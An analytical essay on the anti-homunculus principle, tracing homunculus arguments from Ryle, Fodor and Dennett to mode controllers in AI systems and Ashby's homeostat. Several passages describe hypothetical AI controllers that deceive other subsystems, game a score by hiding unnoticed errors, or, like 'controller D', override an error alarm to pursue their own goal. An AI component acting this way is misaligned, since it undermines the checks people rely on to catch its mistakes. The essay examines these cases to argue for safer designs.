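# The anti-homunculus principle: why a system should not contain an inner agent that chooses its own mode

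## What the principle says

The anti-homunculus principle is a rule for explaining minds and building artificial ones. Many theories of mind and designs for artificial minds include a part that switches the whole system between modes, such as acting, planning and checking. Under the principle, this part must not be an agent with its own goals or choices. Such an agent would itself need explaining, and it could come to prefer one mode for its own reasons.

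Homunculus is Latin for "little man". The philosopher Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, traces the word to thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition, who supposed that an embryo already contains the adult in miniature. Seventeenth-century mechanists rejected these little men because they explained nothing. In the philosophy of mind, the homunculus reappeared as an inner spectator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* describes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the "Cartesian theater", in which the mind sits before a screen, watches incoming perceptions, decides what to do and sends commands to the muscles. This report is concerned more with the deciding than the watching. The exact phrase "anti-homunculus principle" has no agreed source, but the idea is common under other names, such as the "anti-homuncular view" that Morsella, Brauer and colleagues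 credit to another author.

### Modes, controllers and goals

A mode is a setting of the whole system that changes how it works rather than what it knows. A writer who stops to proofread a page knows no more about the subject than before, but looks for different things. The Reflective Ethical Engine's *Control Plane (Precision, Gain, and Mode Regulation)*, a document about a proposed AI architecture, makes the same distinction between how a system operates and what it represents. The controller is the part or process that sets the mode, and telemetry is the measurements of the system's state that the controller reads.

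*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) sketches a machine with all of these pieces. It learns partly by observing and partly by acting, and a controller called System M switches it between the two. System M receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or (in a robot) energy level, and responds by opening and closing the pathways between the other components. It never handles the raw images or motor commands. The paper presents this design as a blueprint that still needs a great deal of work.

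A fixed controller follows a rule that is set beforehand and that experience does not change, while a learned controller gets its rule from training. A controller can be both, on different timescales. Dupoux and colleagues want System M's core rule to be hardwired within a lifetime, as "an evolutionarily fixed transition table" for when to explore, plan and act. They propose to find that rule over many generations, through an outer round of optimisation that imitates evolution.

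The hardest term is "own goal". *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) counts anything desired as a goal, from reaching a state to keeping a norm or maximising a reward, and allows for goals that are only implicit in the agent. A definition that wide could cover every useful controller, and the principle would then forbid controllers altogether. The principle needs a narrower sense, in which a goal is an outcome that the controller selects for, beyond carrying out its rule. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* illustrates the difference with a robot whose fixed program makes it look as if it had a goal. One can test for an own goal by changing the circumstances so that the rule no longer produces the outcome, and seeing whether the controller looks for another way to reach it or keeps applying the rule.

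### Three claims that need separating

People who appeal to the principle often conflate claims about explanation, design and safety, even though each needs its own evidence.

The explanatory claim is that an account of intelligent behaviour must not rest on an inner agent whose own intelligence goes unexplained. Figdor sets out the standard version, which she finds in Dennett, Jerry Fodor, William Lycan and others. A theorist may posit homunculi if each does something different from the capacity being explained, each is simpler than the whole, and the theorist keeps dividing them until the remaining parts need no intelligence. Dennett calls reaching that point "discharging" the homunculus. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, likewise says that "intelligence must be built up of non-intelligent parts." Without a stopping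 point, the explanation threatens to become an infinite regress, a problem associated with Gilbert Ryle.

*Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) restates a similar objection from psychology. Monsell and Driver argued in 2000 that theories of executive control leave all the hard problems to a vague central system. Such theories often don't make clear how neural tissue could implement that system. The paper gives the right kind of answer by specifying circuitry, but only for some control operations.

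Figdor rejects the standard version because scientists often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and to its parts. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and nobody finds this empty, because equations of angular momentum define rotation at both scales. She argues that psychology now has similar equations, such as the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options. Her argument counts against the requirement that the parts always be stupider than the whole. It weakens the explanatory claim above much less, because a part of the brain that "decides" according to a known equation is no longer an unexplained agent.

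The design claim is that a system's builder should not give its controller goals. *Embedded Agency* gives the main reason with a deliberately crude design, in which one subsystem wants accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may decide to fool the first instead of doing its job. *Embedded Agency* concedes that treating the two subsystems as separate agents is not very realistic, but still concludes that a system should not work against itself.

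Their discussion also limits the design claim, because subsystems need goals in order to break a problem into parts. An agent that builds houses may need a part that cares only about stairs, provided that it cares about stairs as parts of houses. In their view, a subgoal is acceptable if it points reliably to the goal of the whole system, and "choose the mode that serves the whole best" might qualify. They explain that this is hard to arrange because the designer has to get a subsystem to do its job, rather than convince the wider system that it is doing it, without giving it the whole system's entire goal.

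A strict hierarchy also has drawbacks. In *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, Bechtel and Huang describe a pyramid of control, like an army's, in which the lower controllers "do not have their own agenda" and only serve the centre. In principle, the levels cannot conflict, but the centre must gather all the relevant information, and innovation can come only from the top. The design also removes agendas only from the lower controllers, so the top controller can still be a homunculus.

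The safety claim is that a controller with goals is a danger to the people who rely on the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between subsystems and sub-entities. An entity can change the goals of its own subsystems at will, although choosing good ones is hard. Once a sub-entity runs a subsystem, the larger entity can no longer change that sub-entity's goals at will. This is especially troublesome with a mode controller, because an agent that decides when the system checks for errors helps determine whether anyone notices its own mistakes.

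A weak controller with a bad goal may do little harm. *Embedded Agency* warns against designs that work only if their subsystems are similarly powerful, and against relying on the whole system to outsmart an intelligent part. Both warnings matter more as the controller becomes more capable.

The three claims are separate in practice. An engineer may be able to explain every step of a controller and still have given it a goal. A psychologist's diagram may include a box labelled "executive" that has no goals but also explains nothing. Someone can also accept the safety claim but reject the design claim because they think the gain in performance is worth the risk.

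### Controllers A, B and C

For example, a program might pay a firm's invoices in "act" mode, and stop paying to review its work in "check" mode. It has an alarm signal between 0 and 1 that rises as the payments look less like the orders on file.

Controller A sets the mode to check whenever the alarm exceeds 0.6, and to act otherwise, so readings of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 produce act, check and act. It violates none of the three claims, because one line explains it and it selects for no outcome beyond its rule. It can still do harm. If the alarm sticks at 0.9, the program checks forever and the firm's suppliers go unpaid. The fault then lies in the alarm and in the designer's trust in it. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a real controller of this general kind for language models. Its code is fixed and reads only numbers, though a less predictable model supplies some of them.

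Controller B learns its rule by training to maximise a score. Suppose that a correct payment earns one point, a wrong one costs *r* points and checking earns nothing. Suppose also that the alarm, *a*, equals the chance that the next payment is wrong. Acting then earns on average

(1 − *a*) − *ra*,

which is above zero only when *a* is below 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is two-thirds, the best rule that B can learn is to check above 0.6, which is exactly A's rule. If *r* is 9, the threshold drops to 0.1. An observer who watched only the modes might therefore be unable to tell A from B.

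B is consistent with the explanatory claim, because the score and the training explain its rule, but it violates the design claim, because its builder gave it an outcome to pursue. The safety claim applies to B only to the extent that the finished controller itself chooses modes for their effect on the score, and training may leave only a threshold. Even a threshold can be the product of a poor score. If the score counts only the errors that somebody finds, training will favour staying in act mode when the errors are ones nobody looks for.

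*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a controller that receives its objective in words. The controller supervises a language model with frozen parameters as it works through mathematical problems. If the model is still reasoning after its first step, the controller reads the latest step and picks one of four actions: let the model continue, ask for the essentials only, skip redundant work, or bring the reasoning to a close. Its instructions are to put a correct answer first and, among correct solutions, to prefer the shortest sufficient reasoning. This objective concerns the quality of the whole system's answer, and the controller has no instruction to favour one mode for its own sake.

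Controller C violates all three claims because it reasons about which mode it prefers. Citing C's good sense to explain why the program checks at the right moments leaves that good sense unexplained. C also has goals by construction. If it prefers acting, it treats an alarm of 0.95 as only one consideration to weigh against that preference.

Some current work defends a controller closer to C than to A. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares two agents that call the same models, send work to the same helpers and have the same budget. It traces the difference between them to how each directs its run: one relies on the accumulated message history, the other on a compact state that a separate assessment stage maintains. The paper concludes that directing the work is itself an agentic process. It argues that judging a growing body of connected work is hard, so the controller needs somewhere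 to keep its conclusions, the ability to investigate before it decides, and more than one step in which to do so.

This is a good argument for a capable controller, but a weaker one for a controller with preferences. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* lists goals, the capacity to act and situational awareness as separate features of an agent, and allows for components that have important aspects of agency without being agents themselves. A controller could keep a memory and gather information before it decides, yet have no preference about which mode it chooses. It is harder to say whether builders can keep ability and preference separate in a trained system.

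### Three questions to ask of any system

To see whether a system keeps to the principle, one can ask:

1. What sets the mode?
2. Does that part gain anything from the result?
3. Where does the judgement behind the rule come from?

| Controller | What sets the mode | Whether it gains | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A comparison with 0.6 | No | The designer's threshold and the alarm |
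| B | A trained rule | Its score steers training; afterwards it may or may not pursue the score | The score, the training and the alarm |
| C | C's own reasoning | Yes, it gets the mode it prefers | Largely C itself |

The answer to the first question need not be a single part. Bechtel and Huang argue that the nervous system is a network of relatively independent controllers with no chief executive. The controllers are coordinated partly because they all get feedback from the same outside world and partly because hormones signal the body's condition to many of them at once. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, also combine their separate evaluations. A designer can therefore remove the chief executive without relying on a single threshold like A's.

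The question of gain is whether the controller itself gains from its choice. A firm may gain a great deal when A sets check mode at the right time, but A gains nothing, because neither its rule nor anything it selects for depends on the check's result.

The question about judgement is there because a controller can look simple when somebody else has done the difficult part. Bechtel and Huang give the example of the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a particular speed. Its designers chose that speed and built it in. Somebody also chose A's threshold of 0.6. By the arithmetic above, that threshold suits a firm for which a wrong payment costs two-thirds of what a correct one earns, but it would be reckless for a firm that loses nine times as much. Whoever chose 0.6 settled that trade-off, whether or not they thought about it.

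Relocated judgement is judgement that has moved out of the controller in this way. It can move into the designer's choices, the controller's inputs or the part that receives the controller's instructions. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) makes the related point that, in language models, architecture can "relocate the dilemma without removing the need for control", since even a refined controller must still decide when to use extra signals, tools or computation. In the invoice program, the obvious place to look for relocated judgement is the alarm. If a language model has to read every invoice and order to produce the alarm's number, most of the intelligence is in the alarm, and A only compares that number with 0.6.

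## Ryle's regress and the attempts to stop it

The explanatory claim gets much of its force from an argument in the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent because the person first thought about how to do it and then followed those thoughts. On this view, a chef recites a recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player runs through the rules and some tactical advice before she moves.

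Ryle had everyday evidence against the legend. Witty people can rarely state the rules by which they make jokes, and people reasoned well long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. But his main objection is a matter of logic:

1. An act is intelligent only if an earlier act of thinking directs it.
2. The earlier thinking must itself be intelligent.
3. Thinking is also an act, so premise 1 applies to it.
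4. Therefore, before any intelligent act, a person must complete an endless series of intelligent acts of thinking.
5. Nobody can do that.
6. People do act intelligently.

Statements 4, 5 and 6 cannot all be true, so at least one of the first three premises must be false. Ryle rejects premise 1. He accepts that people often plan before they act, but denies that all of an act's intelligence comes from the planning. A clown who trips on purpose, at the right moment and without hurting himself, shows his skill in the tripping and need not carry out a second, hidden performance in his head. For Ryle, to act intelligently is to do one thing in a particular way, for example by being ready to notice and correct slips.

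Even a person who consults a rule needs intelligence to pick the right one. Someone who sees a swimmer drowning could recall any of a thousand rules, including a cooking recipe, and has to recognise which is relevant. Applying the rule also takes intelligence. A soldier who has memorised Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to work out what they mean on this battlefield, and any further principle about how to apply them would itself have to be applied.

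A mode controller with a rulebook has the same difficulties. If its rule is "check when the payments look suspicious", something has to recognise a suspicious payment. Controller A avoids this because its rule uses only a number it reads and a number it stores, so there is nothing to interpret.

Philosophers still disagree about what Ryle's argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a common reconstruction, the contemplation argument, which assumes that whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it. It also describes Stanley and Williamson's 2001 reply that this is plausible only for intentional actions, since a clumsy man who falls over is not using any knowledge of how to tumble. If a rule can come to mind without any intentional action, the regress can stop there.

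The blog post *stanley and williamson on ryle knowing* (2009) objects that Ryle held neither of the premises that Stanley and Williamson attribute to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* likewise takes his target to be the view that practical acts count as intelligent only because internal acts accompany them. The numbered version above keeps to that target, but it still faces a similar reply, since someone who thinks the right rule can come to mind automatically will reject premise 2.

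Stanley later defended a reply of this kind, in which automatic mechanisms end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this reply cannot adequately account for skilful action. The objection is also relevant to mode controllers that work automatically. A mechanism that brings a rule to mind without thought ends the regress, but we still need to explain why it brings up the right rule rather than an irrelevant one.

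### When a regress is vicious

An endless series is not always a fault in a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of arithmetic, whose axioms state that every natural number is followed by another. Few people find this endless series worrying, because there is no reason to expect the numbers to run out.

The claim that every event is caused by an earlier one has the same structure, but it requires infinitely many past events, and there is good evidence that past time is finite. Infinitely many events could in principle fit into two minutes if each gap were half as long as the one before, but not if there is a shortest time in which anything can change.

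A regress can also defeat the purpose of a theory. If someone does not understand what it is for a thing to have a property, an explanation that relies on that notion will not help them, even if it is repeated forever. The same regress may be harmless to someone who already understands the notion and only wants to know what in the world makes it true that a thing has a property.

Ryle's regress is vicious in both ways. Thinking takes time, and people's thoughts cannot get shorter without limit, so nobody could finish the series before acting. Even if someone could think infinitely fast, the theory would never explain where intelligence comes from, because each act of thinking would get its intelligence from an earlier one.

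### The regress of modes

The same argument can be made about modes. Suppose an inner chooser decides whether a system acts, plans or checks. The chooser may have modes of its own, such as glancing at the alarm or studying the last hundred payments.

1. An inner chooser chooses every mode.
2. Every chooser is in some mode while it chooses.
3. No choice sets the mode in which the chooser makes that same choice.
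4. Therefore, behind every choice of mode there is another choice of mode, without end.
5. A system with finitely many parts, which has run for a finite time and takes some minimum time over each choice, cannot contain such a series.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, because a chooser must already be working in some way to choose. It can set its own mode for later. For example, controller C might decide today to study tomorrow's payments more carefully, but something also had to set the mode in which C made that decision. Tracing this back through a finite history leads to the mode in which the system started, which no inner chooser chose. Two choosers that set each other's modes have the same problem.

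A fixed rule is a counterexample to premise 1. In ordinary speech, a comparison with 0.6 is not a choice, so A sets the program's mode without any inner chooser. Even if the comparison is called a choice, premise 1 fails one step later, because A always works the same way and nothing inside the program chose that way of working. The designer chose it, but is not part of the running program.

The regress is easy to end, even with a rule that picks modes badly. Tossing a coin every minute would end it as well as A's rule does. Ryle points out that a clock can keep good time and a circus seal can perform its tricks flawlessly, yet we reserve the word "intelligent" for the people responsible for them. Similarly, a stopping rule, good or bad, ends the regress in which a person must decide how much effort to spend on deciding.

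### Inner agents that get simpler

Other theorists kept the inner agents and tried to stop them from causing a regress. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, imagines a little man in the head who has a library. To tie a shoe, the little man looks up the instructions in a book and carries them out one at a time, using wheels, cogs and levers to move the hand.

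The obvious objection is that the little man already knows how to follow instructions. Fodor responds by having him delegate the work. The instruction to take the left end of the lace goes to a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with much narrower jobs, such as looking for signs of a shoelace or bending the fingers of the left hand. According to Fodor, the explanation lies in the instructions, and the little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychologists cannot yet describe.

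Fodor himself uses a version of Ryle's regress. If speaking Latin well required separate instructions from speaking Latin, then doing *that* well would require a third set, and so on. He concludes that someone who speaks Latin well does the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better. By the same reasoning, a controller that switches modes well does not need a second controller to make it switch well.

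The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1961. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes his view that there is a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything." Attneave allowed homunculi inside homunculi, provided that each had some functions that the one inside it lacked. In 1978, Daniel Dennett offered a version that treats a flow chart as the organisation chart of a committee. Each box names a job for a homunculus. Inside the box is another flow chart with stupider homunculi, and so on until the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. Dennett's example of such a job is picking the larger of two numbers.

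The proposal works only if the homunculi become simpler at each step and the series ends in something mechanical. If Attneave's outermost homunculus has twelve functions, and each one inside has at least one fewer, there can be no more than twelve homunculi with anything to do. But if each homunculus had half the intelligence of the one before, the series could go on forever and every member would still have some intelligence. Decomposition contradicts premise 2 of Ryle's argument, because it allows unintelligent processes to direct an intelligent act.

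The invoice program can serve as an example. Start with a supervisor who notices when the payments look wrong and switches the program to check mode. That job seems to need intelligence, so divide it among three clerks:

- The matcher compares each invoice with its order and reports whether they differ in supplier, item, quantity or price.
- The counter adds up the differences over the last five invoices.
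- The switcher sets check mode if the total is above 12, and act mode otherwise.

Five invoices with four entries each make 20 comparisons, so a total of 12 corresponds to an alarm of 0.6. If 13 entries differ, the alarm is 13/20, or 0.65, and the switcher sets check mode.

None of the clerks has to understand fraud, but the switcher still has to find out that 13 is larger than 12. In binary, these numbers are 1101 and 1100. The first three digits from the left are the same, but in the last place 13 has a 1 and 12 has a 0, so 13 is larger. The switcher only has to detect the first place where the digits differ, and a simple electrical circuit can do that.

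The matcher's job reduces to the same operation, because a computer stores each letter as a number, and two numbers are equal if neither is larger than the other. The counter only has to add one for each difference, which another simple circuit can do. No part now needs any intelligence, so the theorist has discharged the supervisor.

The resulting program is cruder than a good human supervisor. Its matcher treats "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" as different suppliers. A matcher that could recognise them as the same would also have to be decomposed, and decomposing one built from a language model would take far longer. Somebody also decided that a wrong price should count no more than a wrong quantity. The decomposition explains how the program applies that decision, but not whether the decision was sensible.

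### Objections from Nizami and Figdor

Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett assume what they need to show. In his account, theorists invoke a homunculus because they think the nervous system contains only meaningless signals, which something has to interpret. That interpreter must be a complete mind, so a homunculus inside another must be equally capable, and this holds even for an insect. Attneave and Dennett make the inner homunculi less intelligent, which in his view changes the definition of a homunculus without solving the problem.

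He also argues that if one homunculus controls two functions, but the homunculus inside it controls one of those two, then the outer one really controls only the other. Repeating this reasoning layer by layer leaves every homunculus in control of a single function, which he thinks contradicts Attneave's scheme. He further objects that even picking the larger of two numbers is something whole people do, so a homunculus that does it is still behaving like a person.

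The best answer is that a definition cannot settle whether simpler parts can do the work. If "homunculus" must mean a complete mind, Attneave and Dennett can call their parts something else, and the circuit will still identify 13 as larger than 12. Nor is comparison a sign of a mind just because people compare numbers, since a pair of scales can show which of two weights is heavier. As for delegation, a finite number of controllers with one function each is not a regress, so Attneave could accept that conclusion.

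Nizami's alternative is also closer to Dennett's than he suggests. He proposes that comparing, interpreting and deciding emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, none of which does these things individually. Like Dennett, he makes a mind out of parts that have no minds. Their remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can explain step by step how that happens. Dennett expects that they can, whereas Nizami suspects that true emergence may be beyond human understanding.

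Nizami is right that Dennett's scheme leaves out most of the steps. He cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued that nobody knows how to reduce purposes and other conscious states to parts that have none. Breaking an invoice supervisor into parts does not answer that argument. Psychologists face the same problem with the mind's supposed executive. Monsell and Driver, whom Nizami also quotes, left open whether their field would find that homunculus "merely fractionated or completely dissolved."

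Another of his points applies directly to fixed controllers. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg told him that a computer's planning and interpretation really happen in the programmer's mind, which makes the programmer the homunculus. This fairly describes where A's threshold came from. But the program can run without the programmer present, so the judgement has been relocated and the system contains no inner agent.

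Psychology also offers examples for Figdor's objection that accepted explanations often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and its parts. Sutton and Barto designed their 1981 model of learning by prediction to apply both to whole animals and to groups of neurons, and a later simulation applied it to patterns of neural activity. If a defender of Dennett insists that the neurons are not *really* predicting, Figdor replies that no evidence could then count against the theory.

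In her view, an explanation has to remove mystery, which it can do without removing the capacity. We need some familiarity with the capacity and an objective test of which things have it. Equations can provide the test. Researchers built the drift-diffusion model from human choices and later used it to study decisions in fruit flies, but they could find out whether it would fit only by experiment.

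*Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober, 1982) gives the best answer to her by distinguishing why someone is seeing something from what seeing is. Suppose that surgeons found clever little men inside somebody's head, connected to the eyes and muscles. Sober thinks that the little men would really explain why that person is now seeing a page or avoiding a wall. This explanation is outrageously false, but it isn't empty. It would not explain what seeing *is*, though, because the little men see too. In the same way, rotating atoms may help to explain why a planet rotates, but not what rotation is. The demand for simpler parts makes sense as an attempt to answer the more general question of what seeing is.

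Figdor knows this distinction and thinks that equations answer the general question. That may be right, but it depends on what the equations describe. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and only then does the person respond. A decision described this way consists of adding and comparing numbers, much as the counter and the switcher do, so no unexplained intelligence remains.

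Her objection also does not affect the regress of modes. Even if some parts of a system choose modes just as the whole system does, a finite system must still have at least one mode that no part chose.

### What the regress leaves open

The regress argument proves that an inner chooser cannot choose every mode. Under the much stronger anti-homunculus principle, no inner agent with goals should choose any mode. Controller D, a fourth controller for the invoice program, is consistent with the proof but violates the principle.

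D's goal is to get as many payments out as possible. At regular intervals, it predicts how many will go out by the end of the day if the program keeps acting and how many if the program stops to check first, then picks the mode with the higher number. Suppose the alarm is at 0.95 and D predicts 400 payments for acting and 350 for checking. D picks act mode, and the firm sends out many payments that are probably wrong. Now suppose the bank threatens to block the account at noon unless the program checks its work. The predictions change to 90 for acting and 350 for checking, so D picks check mode. D changes its behaviour to keep getting the same outcome, which is the mark of having a goal of its own.

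D does not produce a regress. It always works the way its designer fixed, so no second agent has to choose how it works. Decomposition does not rule D out either. D's predictions can come from past payment rates and some arithmetic, and its last step is to compare 400 with 350. A theorist could therefore discharge D completely, down to the circuits, and D would still ignore an alarm of 0.95 for the sake of its payment count.

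Even if a really intelligent chooser must vary how it works, the regress returns only if an agent has to choose every variation. A fixed rule could make D predict more carefully whenever its two numbers are close. D could also choose some of its own methods in advance. The series ends once it reaches a setting that no inner agent chose.

The objection that homunculi fail to explain reasoning does not close the gap. Principia Cybernetica Web objects to picturing the mind as a control centre because the picture is meant to explain how a person reasons but only adds a smaller reasoner. This is a good objection to a theory of reasoning, but an engineer who lets a language model choose a program's modes need not be offering such a theory. The program will run even if nobody can explain the model. As with the little men Sober imagines, citing the model could explain why the program started checking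 at noon, but not what good judgement is.

Sober also concludes that if clever homunculi are possible in principle, Dennett was wrong to call it a category mistake to apply words like "want" to a part of a person. A part of a system might then want something, and whether that would be bad depends on what it wants and what it can do to get it.

The case against goals therefore needs its own premises. D is a bad controller because its goal depends on how many payments go out, not on whether they are correct. A controller that pursued the firm's overall profit, with an accurate cost assigned to every wrong payment, might choose modes better than A does. Ruling out that controller too requires arguing that builders cannot reliably specify such a goal, or that training may give the controller a different one, which is the safety argument about learned mode selectors.

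## Ashby's homeostat: changing modes without choosing them

A machine can keep changing how it works until it works well, without containing anything that chooses the changes. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he set out to explain how a nervous system could be a machine and still adapt, without an agent directing the changes. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them, but it eventually learns to sit where the fire warms it without burning it.

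### How the machine works

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot that can swing to either side of a central position. The angles of the four magnets are the variables that have to stay within bounds.

1. Each unit sends out an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre.
2. The current runs through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets. A fourth coil lets each unit push its own magnet too.
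3. Each connection has a setting for the direction of the push and another for its strength.
4. If the settings suit one another, a displaced magnet produces currents that bring all four magnets back to the centre. Otherwise the pushes reinforce one another and the magnets swing further and further out.
5. When a magnet passes about 45°, a relay closes and that unit's rotary switch steps to a new position, which substitutes new settings.
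6. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within the bound, and then stays where it is.

The usual figure of 390,625 combinations is correct, since each of the four switches has 25 positions (25 × 25 × 25 × 25). It is the number of switch settings rather than the number of different ways of behaving. Ashby took the electrical values from a published table of random numbers and notes that they were not all different. Time's *The Thinking Machine* gives the same total but attributes it to 27 electrical circuits, which does not match Ashby's description.

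In one trial, Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the magnet's own current drove it outwards. The magnet crossed the bound, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

In another trial, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. Nobody had thought of this complication until the machine was finished. The machine became unstable, stepped to new settings and settled down. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

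### Two loops and no preference

Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable. Later accounts often describe it as two loops. In the inner loop, the magnets correct small errors by pushing one another back towards the centre. The outer loop changes the inner loop's settings, but only when a magnet crosses its bound.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse, but only until the plane tilted past the bound. Its switches would then step until they reached a setting that levelled the plane.

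The homeostat's settings are modes, because they change how the units affect one another. A relay and a stepping switch set the mode without comparing settings or predicting their effects, and they keep the first setting that brings the magnet back. A setting that left the magnets swinging to 40° and back forever would last as long as one that brought them to rest. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) calls this kind of regulator a "vetoer", and calls the process "hunt and stick" rather than trial and error.

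The homeostat as a whole arguably has a goal of its own, but the outer loop that controls it does not. The test is whether a system finds a new route to its goal when circumstances change. The machine found a new route to stability when Ashby attached the fibre, and he writes that an ultrastable system "acts selectively". But if someone jammed a magnet at 60°, the switch would keep cycling through its 25 positions until the power ran out, because its rule only provides for stepping. Unlike controller D, the relay has no predictions that could lead it to try something else.

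The magazine article describes the machine as if it had an inner agent. When the magnets swing out of place, the machine is "uncomfortable" and starts to "figure out" how to get comfortable again. Ashby explains why such a machine gives this impression. Someone who can see the magnets but not the switches will see the behaviour change for no visible reason and think the change is spontaneous, while someone who can see both can trace each change to the one before.

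Most of the judgement in the homeostat came from its designer. Ashby decided which variables mattered, where their bounds lay and what should happen when a magnet crossed one. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* assumes throughout that "outside considerations" have already fixed the goal. For a living thing, natural selection has settled much of this. Ashby adds that the bounds have to be narrower than the limits of survival, or the change of behaviour will come too late.

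Ashby left the settings to chance, which saves the designer a lot of work. He estimated that making an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable requires the designer to adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly, while an ultrastable system of that size needs about six specifications.

The homeostat's random search is slow and fails many times. If one setting in a hundred works and each try is independent, the search takes a hundred tries on average. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot with an unmodified homeostat and found that adding units made it slower. Ashby thought that one could "safely" connect an ultrastable pilot to a plane at random, but this is true only if the plane survives the search. An invoice program that changed its rules at random whenever errors passed a limit would risk the firm's money with each change.

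As evidence that living things work this way, Ashby quotes the biologist Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When a stream of irritating particles reaches it, *Stentor* at first carries on as normal. It then bends aside, briefly reverses the water current around its mouth, and finally contracts into its tube. If the particles are still there when it comes out, it contracts at once, although the water is the same as at the start. Ashby infers that some variable inside the animal has jumped to a new value. This is good evidence for changes of mode in a creature without a brain, but weaker evidence for a random search, because *Stentor* usually tries its reactions in the same order.

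### The law of requisite variety

The homeostat has far more settings than it usually needs. But a controller with too few responses has a problem that searching cannot solve. Ashby's law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, quantifies this problem.

Ashby presents the law of requisite variety as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator detects it and gives one response, and a table shows the outcome. In its simplest form, the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. The number of distinct outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

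Suppose that there are twelve kinds of day, which would leave an office 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 degrees too warm. The air conditioner can stay off, remove 4 degrees or remove 8. The condition holds, because under any one setting the twelve kinds of day end at twelve different temperatures. With only three settings for twelve kinds of day, at least one setting must cover four or more of them, and those will end at different temperatures. There must therefore be at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. The following plan achieves that minimum:

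| Degrees too warm without cooling | Setting | Degrees too warm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Off | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | Remove 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | Remove 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

No rule for choosing among the three settings can reduce the four outcomes to three. The air conditioner needs a fourth setting to do that, and twelve settings to end every day at the same temperature.

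The law does not imply that four outcomes are too many. If the people in the office are comfortable at up to 4 degrees above the target, three settings are enough. Having more responses does not guarantee success either, because they may all be wrong.

The minimum also falls if one response deals with several disturbances. In one of Ashby's tables, the regulator has four responses to five disturbances, but it can produce its target every time with only two of them, one of which gives the same result for four of the five disturbances. If an outcome can occur up to *k* times under the same response, the minimum is the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. With *k* = 2, the minimum in the office example would be two.

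This is a difficulty for fixed controllers. Controller A has two modes. If payments can go wrong in twelve ways, and under either mode each leads to a different result, A cannot reduce the number of possible results below six, wherever its designer puts the threshold. A also loses information, because an alarm of 0.7 might mean a misspelt supplier name or a fraud, and A treats them alike. The designer can add modes, measurements and rules, but there may eventually be too many rules to write by hand. Training a controller, or letting a language model decide, then becomes attractive.

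*Meta-brain Models* (Alicea and Parent, 2021) proposes an architecture for artificial agents in which each regulating layer must have more degrees of freedom than the layer it controls. Ashby's law does not require this in general. The number of responses a regulator needs depends on the disturbances, how many of them lead to the same result anyway, and how much variation is acceptable.

A designer can also put the variety inside a mode. If check mode hands each payment to an accountant who can correct all twelve kinds of error, "check" leads to a correct payment in all twelve cases. The accountant now makes the judgement, so A can remain a single comparison. A fixed controller around a language model, such as Gubernaut, might benefit in the same way.

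Ashby's law of requisite variety requires a regulator to have enough different responses, but not to have goals. A lookup table with twelve entries has as many responses as an agent with twelve options. Goals become a risk if the only practical way to get enough responses is to train a controller to pursue an outcome, or to use a model that already has goals.

### The good regulator theorem

People usually cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem by its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves much less than the title suggests. It does not show that a good controller has to understand the world, or that it must have aims in the world.

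Conant and Ashby give the example of an airport. They distinguish the set of all events that may occur there from the smaller set of good ones. They also distinguish events in the control tower, which is the regulator, from those in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and their remaining fuel.

The theorem measures regulation by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become harder to predict. A regulator is best if it makes this entropy as low as possible, and simplest if it does not vary its responses needlessly. According to the theorem, a regulator that is both best and simplest always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

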